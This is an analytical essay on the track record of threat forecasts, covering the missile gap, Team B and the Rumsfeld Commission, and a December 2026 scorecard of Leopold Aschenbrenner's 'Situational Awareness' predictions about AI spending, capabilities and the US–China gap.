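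The Soviet Union had good reasons to build so few. The NTI's *Plesetsk Cosmodrome* explains that its first ICBM, the R-7, needed expensive launch pads and took hours to prepare. Cabell (1961), the CIA's acting director, reported in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*, a paper for the president, that Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy a small force while they developed a better missile, although they could have deployed considerably more. If he was right, the 1957 claim about Soviet capability may have been roughly true, and the mistake was to treat it as a forecast of what the Soviets would build.

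The Soviet Union had meanwhile built 250–300 launchers for medium-range missiles, close to what American analysts had predicted. Most were within range of targets in Europe. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake about ICBMs by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. He told his son that the number did not matter much: "The important thing was that Americans believed in our power."

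The Gaither panel took its picture of Soviet forces from the intelligence agencies, including the same overstated count of army divisions as in 1950. Dulles (1957), in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Dulles) to the Executive Secretary*, found that, with some exceptions, he had already told the Senate every significant claim the report made about Soviet capabilities. The panel expected Soviet ICBMs slightly earlier than the agencies officially did. When it reported, their formal estimate still put the first ones in 1960 or 1961. The CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957) shows that the agencies waited until December to move the date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

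The panel also admitted having "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities and called for better intelligence, even at some risk. That was good advice, and better intelligence eventually exposed the error. But despite these gaps in its knowledge, the panel told the president that the next two years were critical.

Even with corrected numbers, analysts still misread Soviet intentions. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, their projections later in the 1960s underestimated how much the Soviet Union would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force.

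### Bombers on open bases

Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND analyst who had studied the vulnerability of bomber bases since the early 1950s, published "The Delicate Balance of Terror" in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959. He argued that deterrence depends on the weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike, whereas many people assumed that neither side would dare to attack once both had nuclear weapons. The surviving weapons would have to receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through its defences and destroy their targets.

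Losses compound at each step. Suppose a country has 1,000 bombers on a few unprotected bases, one in ten escapes a surprise attack, and half of those reach their targets. The enemy would face retaliation from only 50 bombers. Doubling the fleet on the same bases might add few to that number, because the same attack could destroy the extra aircraft too. Moving the bombers, sheltering them or keeping some ready to take off at short notice could add many more.

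American bomber bases were vulnerable even without a missile gap, because Soviet bombers could also attack them. The Gaither Report listed a surprise bomber attack as a present threat and a missile attack as a later one. It noted that Soviet bombers were also vulnerable on the ground, which made the situation more dangerous because in a crisis each side would have a reason to strike before it lost its own force.

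The number of missiles did affect how urgent the problem was. In February 1960, analysts thought Moscow would need 400–500 ICBMs on launchers to be very confident of severely damaging SAC's bases and unprotected missile sites. At the 50 per cent reliability the agencies had assumed, about two of four missiles would have arrived, perhaps one of them within five nautical miles of its target. ICBMs therefore never threatened to disarm SAC in the years the panel called critical. But protected bases take years to build, so it made sense to start before a large Soviet force existed.

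This part of the panel's programme lasted. By 1960 analysts expected some American bombers to be in the air on alert during any Soviet attack, and some missiles to survive on submarines at sea and in hardened sites (built to withstand a nearby explosion). The United States still relies on hardened silos and submarines. Some of these measures predated both the Gaither Report and Wohlstetter's article. The alert was SAC's own plan, which the panel wanted it to carry out faster, and the missile submarine was already under development. Wohlstetter's article came more than a year after Sprague's briefing, so it probably did more to explain the changes than to start them.

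## How well did outside panels second-guess the intelligence agencies?

In 1976 the CIA let a group of its critics, known as Team B, study its files on Soviet nuclear forces and write a rival assessment. Team B found real faults in the official estimates, but several of its own judgments proved much too alarming. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former Secretary of Defense, challenged the official view of missile threats from smaller states. It worded its main warning so loosely that hardly any later event could have shown it to be wrong.

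### Why the CIA let its critics in

The intelligence agencies overestimated Soviet missile numbers until 1961, then began to underestimate them. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* shows that in 1964 they forecast 400–700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1970, but the Soviet Union had 1,371 by then. They had assumed that Moscow wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack.

By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders that included the physicist Edward Teller, believed that the agencies were still underestimating Soviet progress. It asked President Ford for a "competitive analysis". William Colby, the director of central intelligence, did not approve it, saying he could not see how an improvised group would do a more thorough job than the agencies. His successor, George Bush, approved it in May 1976 against the advice of his top analysts,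 writing "Let her fly!!" Anne Cahn, who later obtained the files, gives this account in an article in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Evaluation of the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Triad* (1994). She points out that Ford was then fighting for the Republican nomination against Ronald Reagan, who accused him of letting the country fall behind.

Two of the three B teams dealt with technical questions. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", dealt with Soviet objectives and was led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian. Its advisers included Paul Nitze and a younger official, Paul Wolfowitz. The team acknowledged in its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that the organisers had "deliberately selected" people with a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies held. Its members had the same data as the official analysts but at most twelve weeks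 to digest it, and they admitted that the result had flaws.

The assignment was also lopsided. Bush's office asked Team B whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates allowed. Ambiguous evidence can support a good case for several conclusions, so a "yes" would not show that Team B's case was better than the agencies'.

### Judging the Soviets by American assumptions

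Team B mainly accused the agencies' analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. Satellites and listening devices showed analysts what Moscow was building but not why. Analysts need some idea of a weapons programme's purpose to interpret it, and if they never state that idea, they tend to assume the purpose their own country would have. Most Americans thought of nuclear war as mutual suicide, so American analysts supposed that Soviet leaders wanted missiles for deterrence, would be content with parity, and would then prefer to spend money on living standards.

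Pipes's team thought Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It cited Soviet military writings, a costly civil defence programme and more than 700 sites hardened against nuclear attack, about half of them for military commanders. It concluded that Moscow was committed to "global Soviet hegemony" and that the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

The failed forecasts of the 1960s support Team B's charge that analysts were mirror-imaging, or projecting their own assumptions onto the Soviets. But the same habit had helped produce the overestimates of 1960. Mirror-imaging can make estimates too low or too high, yet Team B treated it as a reason to expect only underestimates.

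The evidence about Soviet aims was also more ambiguous than Pipes's team allowed. A government may build shelters because it expects to win a nuclear war or because it fears an attack. The Gaither panel, which wanted to prevent a war, had urged Eisenhower to build them. The team also quoted an eighteenth-century Russian commander's "science of conquest" as proof that Russian military thought was distinctly offensive. According to Cahn, Garthoff pointed out that the phrase means "the science of winning", which every army studies.

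Team B sometimes reasoned from American practice. Official analysts thought a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, was meant mainly for targets in Europe and China, because it could not fly to the United States and back without refuelling. Team B replied that the American air force planned to refuel its FB-111, which had an even shorter range, and send it against the Soviet Union. The comparison showed that the Backfire could attack the United States if refuelled, but it was weak evidence that Soviet commanders planned to use it that way.

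### How the forecasts turned out

When Team B wrote, the Soviet Union had a little over 20 Backfire bombers in service. The team expected "perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984", but the actual number that year was 235. Team B had argued that so many Backfires, together with another new bomber, would be more than Moscow needed for nearby targets, which suggested that some were meant for the United States. That inference was much weaker with fewer than half as many Backfires.

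Team B made a more basic error of reasoning about submarines. American missile submarines were hard to find by sound, and the Soviet Union was spending heavily on other methods, such as detecting a submarine's wake or its effect on the Earth's magnetic field, but no such system had appeared. Team B wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand", and that the Soviets might therefore already have deployed some without being detected.

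The obvious alternative explanation was that the research had not worked. Failing to find the system should have made analysts less confident that it existed, even if it was easy to hide. The same was true of the Soviet launch sites that nobody could find in 1960. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent belief that Moscow has deployed a working system, and thinks American intelligence would miss it nine times in ten. If a search finds nothing, that belief should fall to 0.18/0.98, or about 18 per cent. Heavy spending might justify a higher starting figure, but finding nothing cannot then raise it.

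Team B did have a fair complaint here. In the official estimate, the agencies gave the Soviets little chance of success over the next ten years, but conceded that American knowledge of Soviet research was poor. Team B was "certain that these probabilities are not zero", and asked for a review by neutral scientists. That was good advice, though the official forecast turned out right. In an April 1981 assessment, which Garthoff reprints, the CIA expected Soviet capabilities against missile submarines to "remain poor" in the 1980s. In 1993 Eleanor Chelimsky of the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that submerged missile submarines were even harder to detect than people generally understood.

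Team B thought that the scale of Soviet research on lasers and particle beams for missile defence was "difficult to overestimate". The head of Air Force intelligence, who had briefed the team, believed that one site in Kazakhstan was for testing beam weapons. It turned out to be for testing nuclear rocket engines.

Team B also wrote that competition from the civilian economy was unlikely to constrain Soviet strategic forces in the foreseeable future. In 1983 Robert Gates, a deputy director of the CIA, told Congress that Soviet purchases of military hardware had been "almost flat" from 1976 to 1981, and that the trend seemed to have continued since. The slowdown began in the same year that Team B warned of an intense build-up. In 1986 the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that total Soviet defence spending had grown by 2 per cent a year between 1974 and 1985, half the earlier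 rate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*.

These figures are only an indirect test of Team B's claim, because they cover all weapons and do not show whether economic trouble caused the slowdown. Even with flat purchases, the Soviet Union was still getting new weapons every year. The CIA's *Sanitized Version of Paper Given to Joint Economic Committee* (1983), an internal note about the testimony, shows that the deputy director for intelligence wanted readers reminded to consider the trends alongside actual spending and capabilities. The Baltimore Sun's *Spending Rate for Arms Held Cut by Soviet* (1985) reported that by early 1985 the CIA had seen some acceleration since 1983. The agency had been late to notice the slowdown. In its 1981 assessment, it thought Soviet defence spending might grow by as much as 4 per cent a year throughout the decade.

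Team B's defenders can fairly point out that the agencies had made errors just as large, in both directions.

| Forecast | Made by | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet heavy bombers | Agencies, 1955–57 | 700–800 | No more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| Soviet ICBMs by mid-1970 | Agencies, 1964 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| Soviet ICBMs by mid-1976 | Agencies, 1966 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |
| Backfires by early 1984 | Team B, 1976 | Perhaps 500 | 235 |

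This record was a good reason to invite outside criticism, but not from only one side, since the agencies' estimates had been too high before they were too low.

### The leaks and the Committee on the Present Danger

In March 1976, several critics of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, met for lunch in Washington and agreed to form the Committee on the Present Danger. The group, which included Nitze, took its name from one that had campaigned for rearmament in 1950. It circulated a draft statement within a month, before Bush had approved the Team B exercise or chosen its members. The committee published its statement on 11 November, nine days after Jimmy Carter won the presidential election, and warned of a "Soviet drive for dominance based upon an unparalleled military buildup".

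The statement closely resembled Team B's conclusions, but this is not good evidence that Team B influenced the committee, because Pipes, Nitze and another member, William Van Cleave, had leading roles in both and the committee had begun first. Opinion was also moving for other reasons. Ford had stopped using the word "détente" in March. The CIA had raised its estimate of the share of national product that the Soviet Union spent on its military from 6–8 per cent to 10–15 per cent, because it had concluded that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than it had thought. Many people wrongly took the increase to mean that Moscow was buying more weapons.

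Team B gave the campaign publicity and the prestige of secret information. The Boston Globe published the first leak in October, but other newspapers ignored it. The New York Times led with Team B on 26 December, and three congressional committees promised hearings. Cahn reports that Bush, who had been furious about the first leak, agreed to meet the Times reporter after Carter declined to keep him in his job. The Senate's inquiry did not identify the leakers.

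That inquiry produced the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). The committee rejected a press claim that Team B had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees". It found that the agencies had a productive exchange with the two technical teams, but little exchange of views with Pipes's team on the broader issues. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still credits Team B with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. The committee interviewed people on both sides soon after the exercise, so its more modest account is probably more accurate.

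Views changed more outside the agencies. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote in 1978 that the idea of a Soviet drive for superiority had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy" in about a year. According to Cahn, officials in the Carter administration paid Team B little attention. Reagan then campaigned in 1980 on a "window of vulnerability", a period in which Soviet missiles could supposedly destroy the American deterrent, and appointed leading members of the Committee on the Present Danger to senior posts. By then Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan, which frightened far more voters than a secret report could. Reagan's appointees already believed what Team B had written. Team B probably strengthened their case, but it is hard to name a weapon or budget that would have been different without it.

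### The Rumsfeld Commission

In 1995 the agencies estimated that no additional country would threaten the continental United States with long-range missiles before 2010. Critics in Congress thought the agencies had played down foreign help and the ease of turning a satellite launcher into a missile. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat* repeats these charges. Robert Gates, a retired CIA director, reviewed the estimate and found "no breach of the integrity of the intelligence process", according to PBS. Congress nevertheless set up a commission to examine the threat.

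The Rumsfeld Commission's nine members were a more balanced group than Team B. The physicist Richard Garwin, a Democratic nominee, explains in *What we did* (1998) that Republican leaders in Congress nominated six members and Democratic leaders three. The commission's *Executive Summary* (1998) lists Wolfowitz, who had advised Team B, among the members. The commission's task was to assess the threat, not to recommend a response, and it reported unanimously on 15 July 1998 after six months' work.

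The Rumsfeld Commission's central finding in 1998 was that North Korea and Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States with ballistic missiles "within about five years of a decision to acquire such a capability", and Iraq within ten. The commission added that the United States might not know about such a decision for several of those years.

On 31 August, less than seven weeks later, North Korea tried to launch a satellite with a three-stage rocket, which flew over Japan. The third stage failed, but American analysts had not expected the rocket to have one. The launch was good evidence for the critics' point about satellite launchers. Many people thought it confirmed the whole report, although it did not show that North Korea could deliver a warhead to the United States.

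North Korea first successfully tested a missile of intercontinental range in July 2017, nineteen years after the report. Iran has still not publicly tested one. The forecast for Iraq can't be checked because the United States invaded in 2003. The 1995 estimate, which Congress had found unsatisfactory, was right about the period it covered.

### Why "within five years of a decision" is so hard to refute

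To prove the commission wrong, a critic would have to find a government that decided to build such a missile, kept trying, and did not have one about five years later. But the date of the decision is secret, and the commission said that Washington might miss it. If North Korea had no missile by 2003, a defender could say that it had not decided to build one by 1998. If it still had none by 2010, the defender could move the decision to after 2005. When North Korea flew one in 2017, the decision could have been as recent as 2012. Iran's lack of a missile also fits the commission's claim, because Iran may never have decided to build one.

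The Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise?* tries to work out when the five years began from the commission's statement that North Korea and Iran were "even now pursuing" missiles that could directly threaten American territory. If that means both had already decided to acquire them, the five years ended in about 2003, and the commission was wrong by fourteen years about North Korea and by at least twenty-three about Iran. The association calls the report "spectacularly wrong". Its reading of "pursuing" is reasonable, because most people would say that a government pursuing a weapon has decided to acquire it. But a defender of the commission can reply that pursuing better missiles is not the same as committing to a weapon that can reach America, and that North Korea suspended long-range tests from 1999 to 2006. Nobody outside the two governments can settle whether they had already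 decided.

Readers wanted to know how likely an attack-ready missile was by a given date. That depends on how likely a country is to have decided to build one, and how likely it is to succeed in time once it has decided. If there was a 40 per cent chance that North Korea had decided by 1998, and a 50 per cent chance that a country would succeed within five years of deciding, the chance of a missile by 2003 was 20 per cent (leaving aside faster programmes that started later). The commissioners addressed only how soon a country could succeed after deciding, without giving a probability, and left readers to estimate the chance that it had decided.

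Many readers assumed that the decision on which the Rumsfeld Commission's finding depended had already been made. In 1998, the Heritage Foundation's *The Rumsfeld Commission Corrects Faulty Assessment* stated that a Third World country could develop and deploy a missile threat "in as little as five years". It left out the condition about a decision, which made the finding almost a dated forecast. Participants in the missile-gap debate had similarly dropped footnotes about Soviet production capacity.

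The best defence of the commission is that it was warning of what could happen, not forecasting what would. Such a warning is useful when a missile defence takes ten years to build and an enemy needs only five to build a missile, because waiting for proof of the enemy's decision would mean starting too late. But the same argument would justify preparing against any hostile country with a rocket industry, so a government also needs to know how likely each threat is and what the preparations would cost. The commissioners could have given a probability that North Korea would test an intercontinental missile by the end of 2003. They could also have tied the five years to something satellites could see, such as the first ground test of a large enough engine.

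The Arms Control Association says the report helped end the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited American and Soviet defences since 1972. The United States left the treaty in 2002. By then Rumsfeld was Secretary of Defense and could press for missile defence directly, so the influence of his report is difficult to separate from that of his appointment.

### What would a fair contest need?

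Senators disagreed about whether Team B was a fair test. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome, and that panels with a single perspective, hard or soft, were undesirable. It also criticised the agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to debate "prestigious and articulate" opponents. Senator Gary Hart went further, calling the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He noted that the agencies already allowed dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people on the official side than the CIA or the State Department.

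Moynihan replied that a panel meant to find out why the estimates had been too low would naturally consist of people who thought they had been. In 1962, he argued, a similar exercise might have used analysts who had doubted the missile gap. This is a good argument for recruiting critics, but it assumes the organisers already know which way the current estimate is wrong. In 1976 they knew only that the estimates of the 1960s had been too low. A third team, searching the same files for signs of exaggeration by the agencies, might have noticed that Soviet arms purchases were levelling off.

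Senator Malcolm Wallop objected to his own committee's refusal to say which side was right about the Soviet Union. He thought it "logically impossible" to judge the quality of two arguments without asking which was more accurate. In 1978 it was too early to know, but the organisers could have prepared for a later judgment by having each team write down, before seeing the other's work, how many Backfire bombers it expected in 1984, how fast Soviet arms spending would grow, and how sure it was of each answer. Forecasters have since tested better ways to run such contests.

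Balanced membership did not ensure that a panel's claims could be tested. Rumsfeld's commission was bipartisan and unanimous, but it adopted a statement that almost no evidence could contradict. Team B was one-sided, but it included a number and a date in its prediction about the Backfire bomber, so anyone could see by 1984, three years into Reagan's presidency, that the forecast was wrong.

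## What did "Situational Awareness" change, and how have its forecasts held up?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a 22-year-old whom OpenAI had recently fired, published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay about the next decade of AI. He thought AI might be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and he expected the American government to take charge of the technology soon afterwards. There is little evidence that the essay changed policy. It had a clearer effect on investors, several of whom backed a fund he named after it. By December 2026 his forecasts of spending and test scores had held up well, but Chinese models were much closer to American ones than he had expected, and no government project had begun.

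### From faster computers to a government project

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He says OpenAI fired him for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company considered a leak (*Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, The New Atlantis).

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) expected growing computing power to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) possible by about 2027. By AGI he meant AI that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. Labs could then set hundreds of millions of copies to work on AI research and fit a decade of progress into a year or less. The result would be superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than any person. A country that had it a year or two before its rivals could defeat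 them easily, so he expected China to join the race. China could catch up by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing the algorithms, which he thought American labs guarded no better than an ordinary start-up would.

In a later chapter, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner drew the political conclusion that by 2027 or 2028 the leading labs would "voluntarily" merge, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The labs might stay nominally private and deal with the government much as Boeing does. He described his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", yet in the same chapter he called the project "the only sane one" of the available options. He was therefore both predicting the project and recommending it, and readers who accept that it is inevitable have less reason to ask whether it is wise.

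Aschenbrenner grew more confident as his argument went on. He began by calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", with large error bars and a "very real chance" that progress would stall for lack of training data. In a later chapter, he wrote without qualification that the national AGI project "will be on". But he expected the government to act because AGI was close, so he should have been less confident in the project than in AGI. If there were a 60 per cent chance that AGI is in sight by 2027, a 60 per cent chance that officials then agree it will decide wars, and a 60 per cent chance that they then respond with a national project rather than contracts or regulation, the chance of all three would be about 22 per cent.

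Aschenbrenner's method partly explains the tone of "Situational Awareness". Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, quotes him telling an interviewer that he had a lot of uncertainty and was "trying to tell the modal story". The modal story is the most likely one, but it can still be improbable when many others are possible.

### Which steps are measured, and which are judgements?

Aschenbrenner called his method "counting the OOMs". An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten. He counted growth in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for how much more efficient the algorithms have become. If a new method can produce an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power, effective compute has risen by one OOM. The table follows the steps in the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*.

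| Step | His figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power | 0.5 OOMs a year | Estimates by the research group Epoch AI for known models |
| Better algorithms | 0.5 OOMs a year | Measured for image recognition from 2012 to 2021; rougher estimates for language models |
| Total growth from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 | About 5 OOMs, with a range of 3 to 6 | Extrapolation |
| Turning chatbots into agents | None on the same scale | Test results for separate techniques |
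| What 5 OOMs would buy | Another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Judgement |
| Whether that would be AGI | "Strikingly plausible" | Judgement |

Half an order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of about 3.2. Two such gains multiply to a factor of ten, so effective compute grows tenfold each year. Over four years that would be a 10,000-fold increase, but Aschenbrenner forecast a 100,000-fold increase. Most of the difference arises because he wrote of "four years" after GPT-4, but OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, almost five years before the end of 2027.

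Aschenbrenner's full range for the next increase runs from a thousandfold to a millionfold, or 3 to 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs). He estimated that the step from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-4 had taken 4.5 to 6 OOMs. The low end of his range for the next increase is only about a thirtieth of his smallest estimate for the last one, so his forecast includes the possibility of a much smaller jump than the one he described.

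Aschenbrenner's growth rates were reasonable when he wrote, though the rate for algorithms was less certain because leading labs had stopped publishing their improvements. His inference from computing power to ability is weaker. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and reasoned that another increase of the same size would produce something like an expert with a doctorate. He admitted that comparing AI with human intelligence was "difficult and flawed". GPT-4 could pass most school exams but, unlike many teenagers, could not work alone for a day, so its position on such a scale depends on which abilities one counts.

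He called the gains from turning models into agents the "hardest to quantify". He thought models were "hobbled" because they answered at once, forgot earlier work and could not use a computer as people do. There was good evidence that fixing such problems helped. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had found that tools, supporting software and better training after the main run raised GPT-4's success rate on METR's agent tasks from 5 per cent to nearly 40 per cent. But a higher score on one set of tasks does not convert into a number of OOMs.

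He did attempt one conversion, from thinking time to training. A model in 2024 could usefully "think" for the equivalent of a few minutes, and he asked what would happen if it could think for months, using about 10,000 times (four OOMs) as many words. In a study of the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs more thinking time was worth about one OOM more training. At that rate, four OOMs of thinking would be worth about three of training, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Nobody knew whether the Hex result would carry over to office work or science. But he was right that longer thinking would matter, as OpenAI showed within months by releasing o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Dubach regards this as real foresight, because no such product existed at the time of the forecast.

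Aschenbrenner's forecast of superintelligence uses the same trend. Ten years of progress at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year adds up to five orders of magnitude, so making that progress in one year would require research to go ten times as fast. Aschenbrenner had no measurement of how much automated researchers would speed up AI research. The first serious evidence suggests a smaller effect so far. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

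### Did the essay influence officials?

The essay quickly reached people interested in national security. In August, Kannegieter (2024) warned them in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the essay's case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. In September, Ivanka Trump, who had advised her father in his first term, recommended the essay on social media. Her recommendation shows that it had reached someone close to political power, but no senior official seems to have said publicly that it changed their mind.

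The Biden administration had also restricted sales of advanced chips to China before Aschenbrenner wrote "Situational Awareness", and he praised the controls. Policy later moved partly the other way. According to Dubach, the Trump administration scrapped a rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips in May 2025, and in December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China some powerful chips in return for a quarter of the revenue.

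The most promising case for the influence of "Situational Awareness" is the November 2024 annual report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body set up by Congress. The commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It also proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the Defense Department to give their supplies its highest priority rating.

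*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, mentions the recommendation and the essay together. It credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream, but adds that people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years. Aschenbrenner, however, wrote that most of his friends in San Francisco had never considered a government project and were surprised by the idea. The timing makes it plausible that some commissioners had read the essay.

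There is no documented link, however, and the proposals differ. Aschenbrenner wanted the labs to merge and work under military-grade security and a government chain of command. The commission's recommendation included none of this. Both proposals aim to win a race to AGI and use the Manhattan Project as a comparison, but that is probably the most familiar comparison for any large government technology programme, so each could easily have arrived at it independently.

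Congress did not fund the programme. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which put the Energy Department's national laboratories to work on AI for science. Dubach notes that the order explicitly invoked the Manhattan Project, but it left the AI companies separate and competing.

### Investors and AI researchers

The evidence that the essay influenced investors is stronger. According to Dubach, Aschenbrenner described four people as anchor investors in his fund: Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) says the essay greatly raised his profile and earned him the trust of major technology investors.

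But Aschenbrenner may have persuaded the fund's first backers in person. He launched the fund alongside the essay, and on 23 June 2024, less than three weeks after the essay was published, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) already described him as the founder of an investment firm. The essay is a better explanation for later investments, though the fund's early profits would have attracted investors too.

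"Situational Awareness" cannot explain the wider investment boom, which had begun before it was published. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner reported that Nvidia's annualised data-centre sales had risen from about $14 billion to about $90 billion in the year before he published.

AI researchers had less to learn from Aschenbrenner, because many of his ideas came from them. He thanked Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led his team at OpenAI, and wrote that his material came from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". Axios called the essay a useful synthesis of "high-level Silicon Valley conversations". It still interested some readers in 2025, when a group of friends spent two and a half months reading it a few pages a day to check its predictions, according to AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025). The essay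 probably did much more to spread a view beyond San Francisco than to create one there.

### How the forecasts stood in December 2026

Several people have published scorecards, and their methods affect their results. Dubach used evidence up to 21 May 2026 and found that most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure were holding up, while most of the political ones were not. He says this is because computing power follows steady trends and politics does not. That is plausible, but many of the political forecasts also had later deadlines. Dubach also credits Aschenbrenner with a market forecast that Aschenbrenner had only quoted from the chip company AMD.

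In a June post titled *Situational Awareness*, Edison (2026) graded eight predictions as three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. Edison used AI to gather the evidence and help write the post, which carries a notice that more than 30 per cent of the text is probably AI-generated. But Edison also stated in advance what would change each grade, and judged ambiguous claims by what a careful reader in 2024 would have understood. Both scorecards are useful for finding evidence, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because people and chatbots searching for the same claims tend to find the same web pages.

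The grades below use later figures where they exist.

| Kind of claim | What Aschenbrenner claimed | Position in December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | American labs could not keep their secrets from a determined foreign state | Outside investigators also found weak security | Probably right |
| Dated forecast | World AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026 | Four companies alone planned about $740 billion of capital spending | Right |
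| Dated forecast | AI using the equivalent of 5 per cent of American electricity in 2026 | Demand was rising fast, but AI's exact share is uncertain | Direction right, level unclear |
| Dated forecast | Models mastering GPQA, a science test at doctoral level, within "the next generation or two" | The best score rose from about 60 to 94 per cent | Right |
| Dated forecast | A big technology company earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026 | Apparently none had by then | Late |
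| Dated forecast | Agents that resemble remote co-workers by 2027 | The best agent matched professionals on 41 per cent of freelance projects | On course |
| Dated forecast | American labs far ahead of open models within a couple of years | The best open model, a Chinese one, was about three months behind | Wrong so far |
| Dated forecast | AGI by 2027 | A year left | Open |
| Dated forecast | A government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | None | Open, with little sign of it |
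| Intention | China's leaders would make an all-out effort once they saw what AGI meant | Chinese plans still stressed practical uses | Little sign of it |
| Consequence | Without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China by mid-2026 | Chinese labs caught up, but nobody has shown that theft was the reason | Cannot yet be graded |
| Remedy | A government project would protect the American lead and make superintelligence safer | Nobody has tried it | Untested |

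His spending forecast is his clearest success. Fortune (October 2026), in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, gives the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which add up to about $740 billion at the top of the companies' ranges. Some of that is for warehouses and ordinary computing, but if two-thirds is for AI, these four companies alone reach his forecast for the whole world.

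"Situational Awareness" also argued early that electricity would hold back American data centres more than chips would. Dubach reports that waiting times for large gas turbines have since reached six years. The 5 per cent figure for AI's share of American electricity is harder to check. The Energy Department estimated that data centres of every kind used 4.4 per cent in 2023, and AI was only part of that.

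"Situational Awareness" forecast annual AI revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026, which was optimistic even by its own assumptions. It started from OpenAI's annual rate of $2 billion in February 2024 and assumed that revenue would double every six months. Reaching $100 billion would take between five and six doublings, or until the end of 2026. The paper also applied OpenAI's growth rate to much larger companies such as Google and Microsoft. Microsoft reported $13 billion a year from AI in January 2025, and Dubach found that Google was still below $100 billion in May 2026.

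AI agents have improved very quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for the company's newest public model. That is still short of the "drop-in remote worker" Aschenbrenner described, which could join a company and complete projects alone for weeks. But at this rate, it would be rash to judge his AGI forecast wrong a year before its date.

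### China caught up another way

Aschenbrenner's forecasts were least accurate about the gap between American labs and everyone else. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he argued that open models, which anyone can download, would fall behind because the leading labs no longer published their best ideas. He predicted that a few American labs would have an advantage equivalent to "10x, 100x, or more" computing power, unless they let their secrets leak.

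In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Raschka calculated that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public American one. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner assumed, a three-month lead amounts to about 1.8 times as much effective compute. The true gap is larger, because American labs don't release their strongest models, but it would have to be a full year to reach the factor of ten at the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range.

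His defenders can point to the words "unless" and "leak". Other people also worried about lab security. The Washington Times (2024) reported that investigators from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, had heard of lab employees working on their laptops in a nearby Starbucks. More than a year later, War on the Rocks (2025) still described the most advanced American research as "critically vulnerable to theft and sabotage". If Chinese spies took the key algorithms, the narrow gap would confirm his warning.

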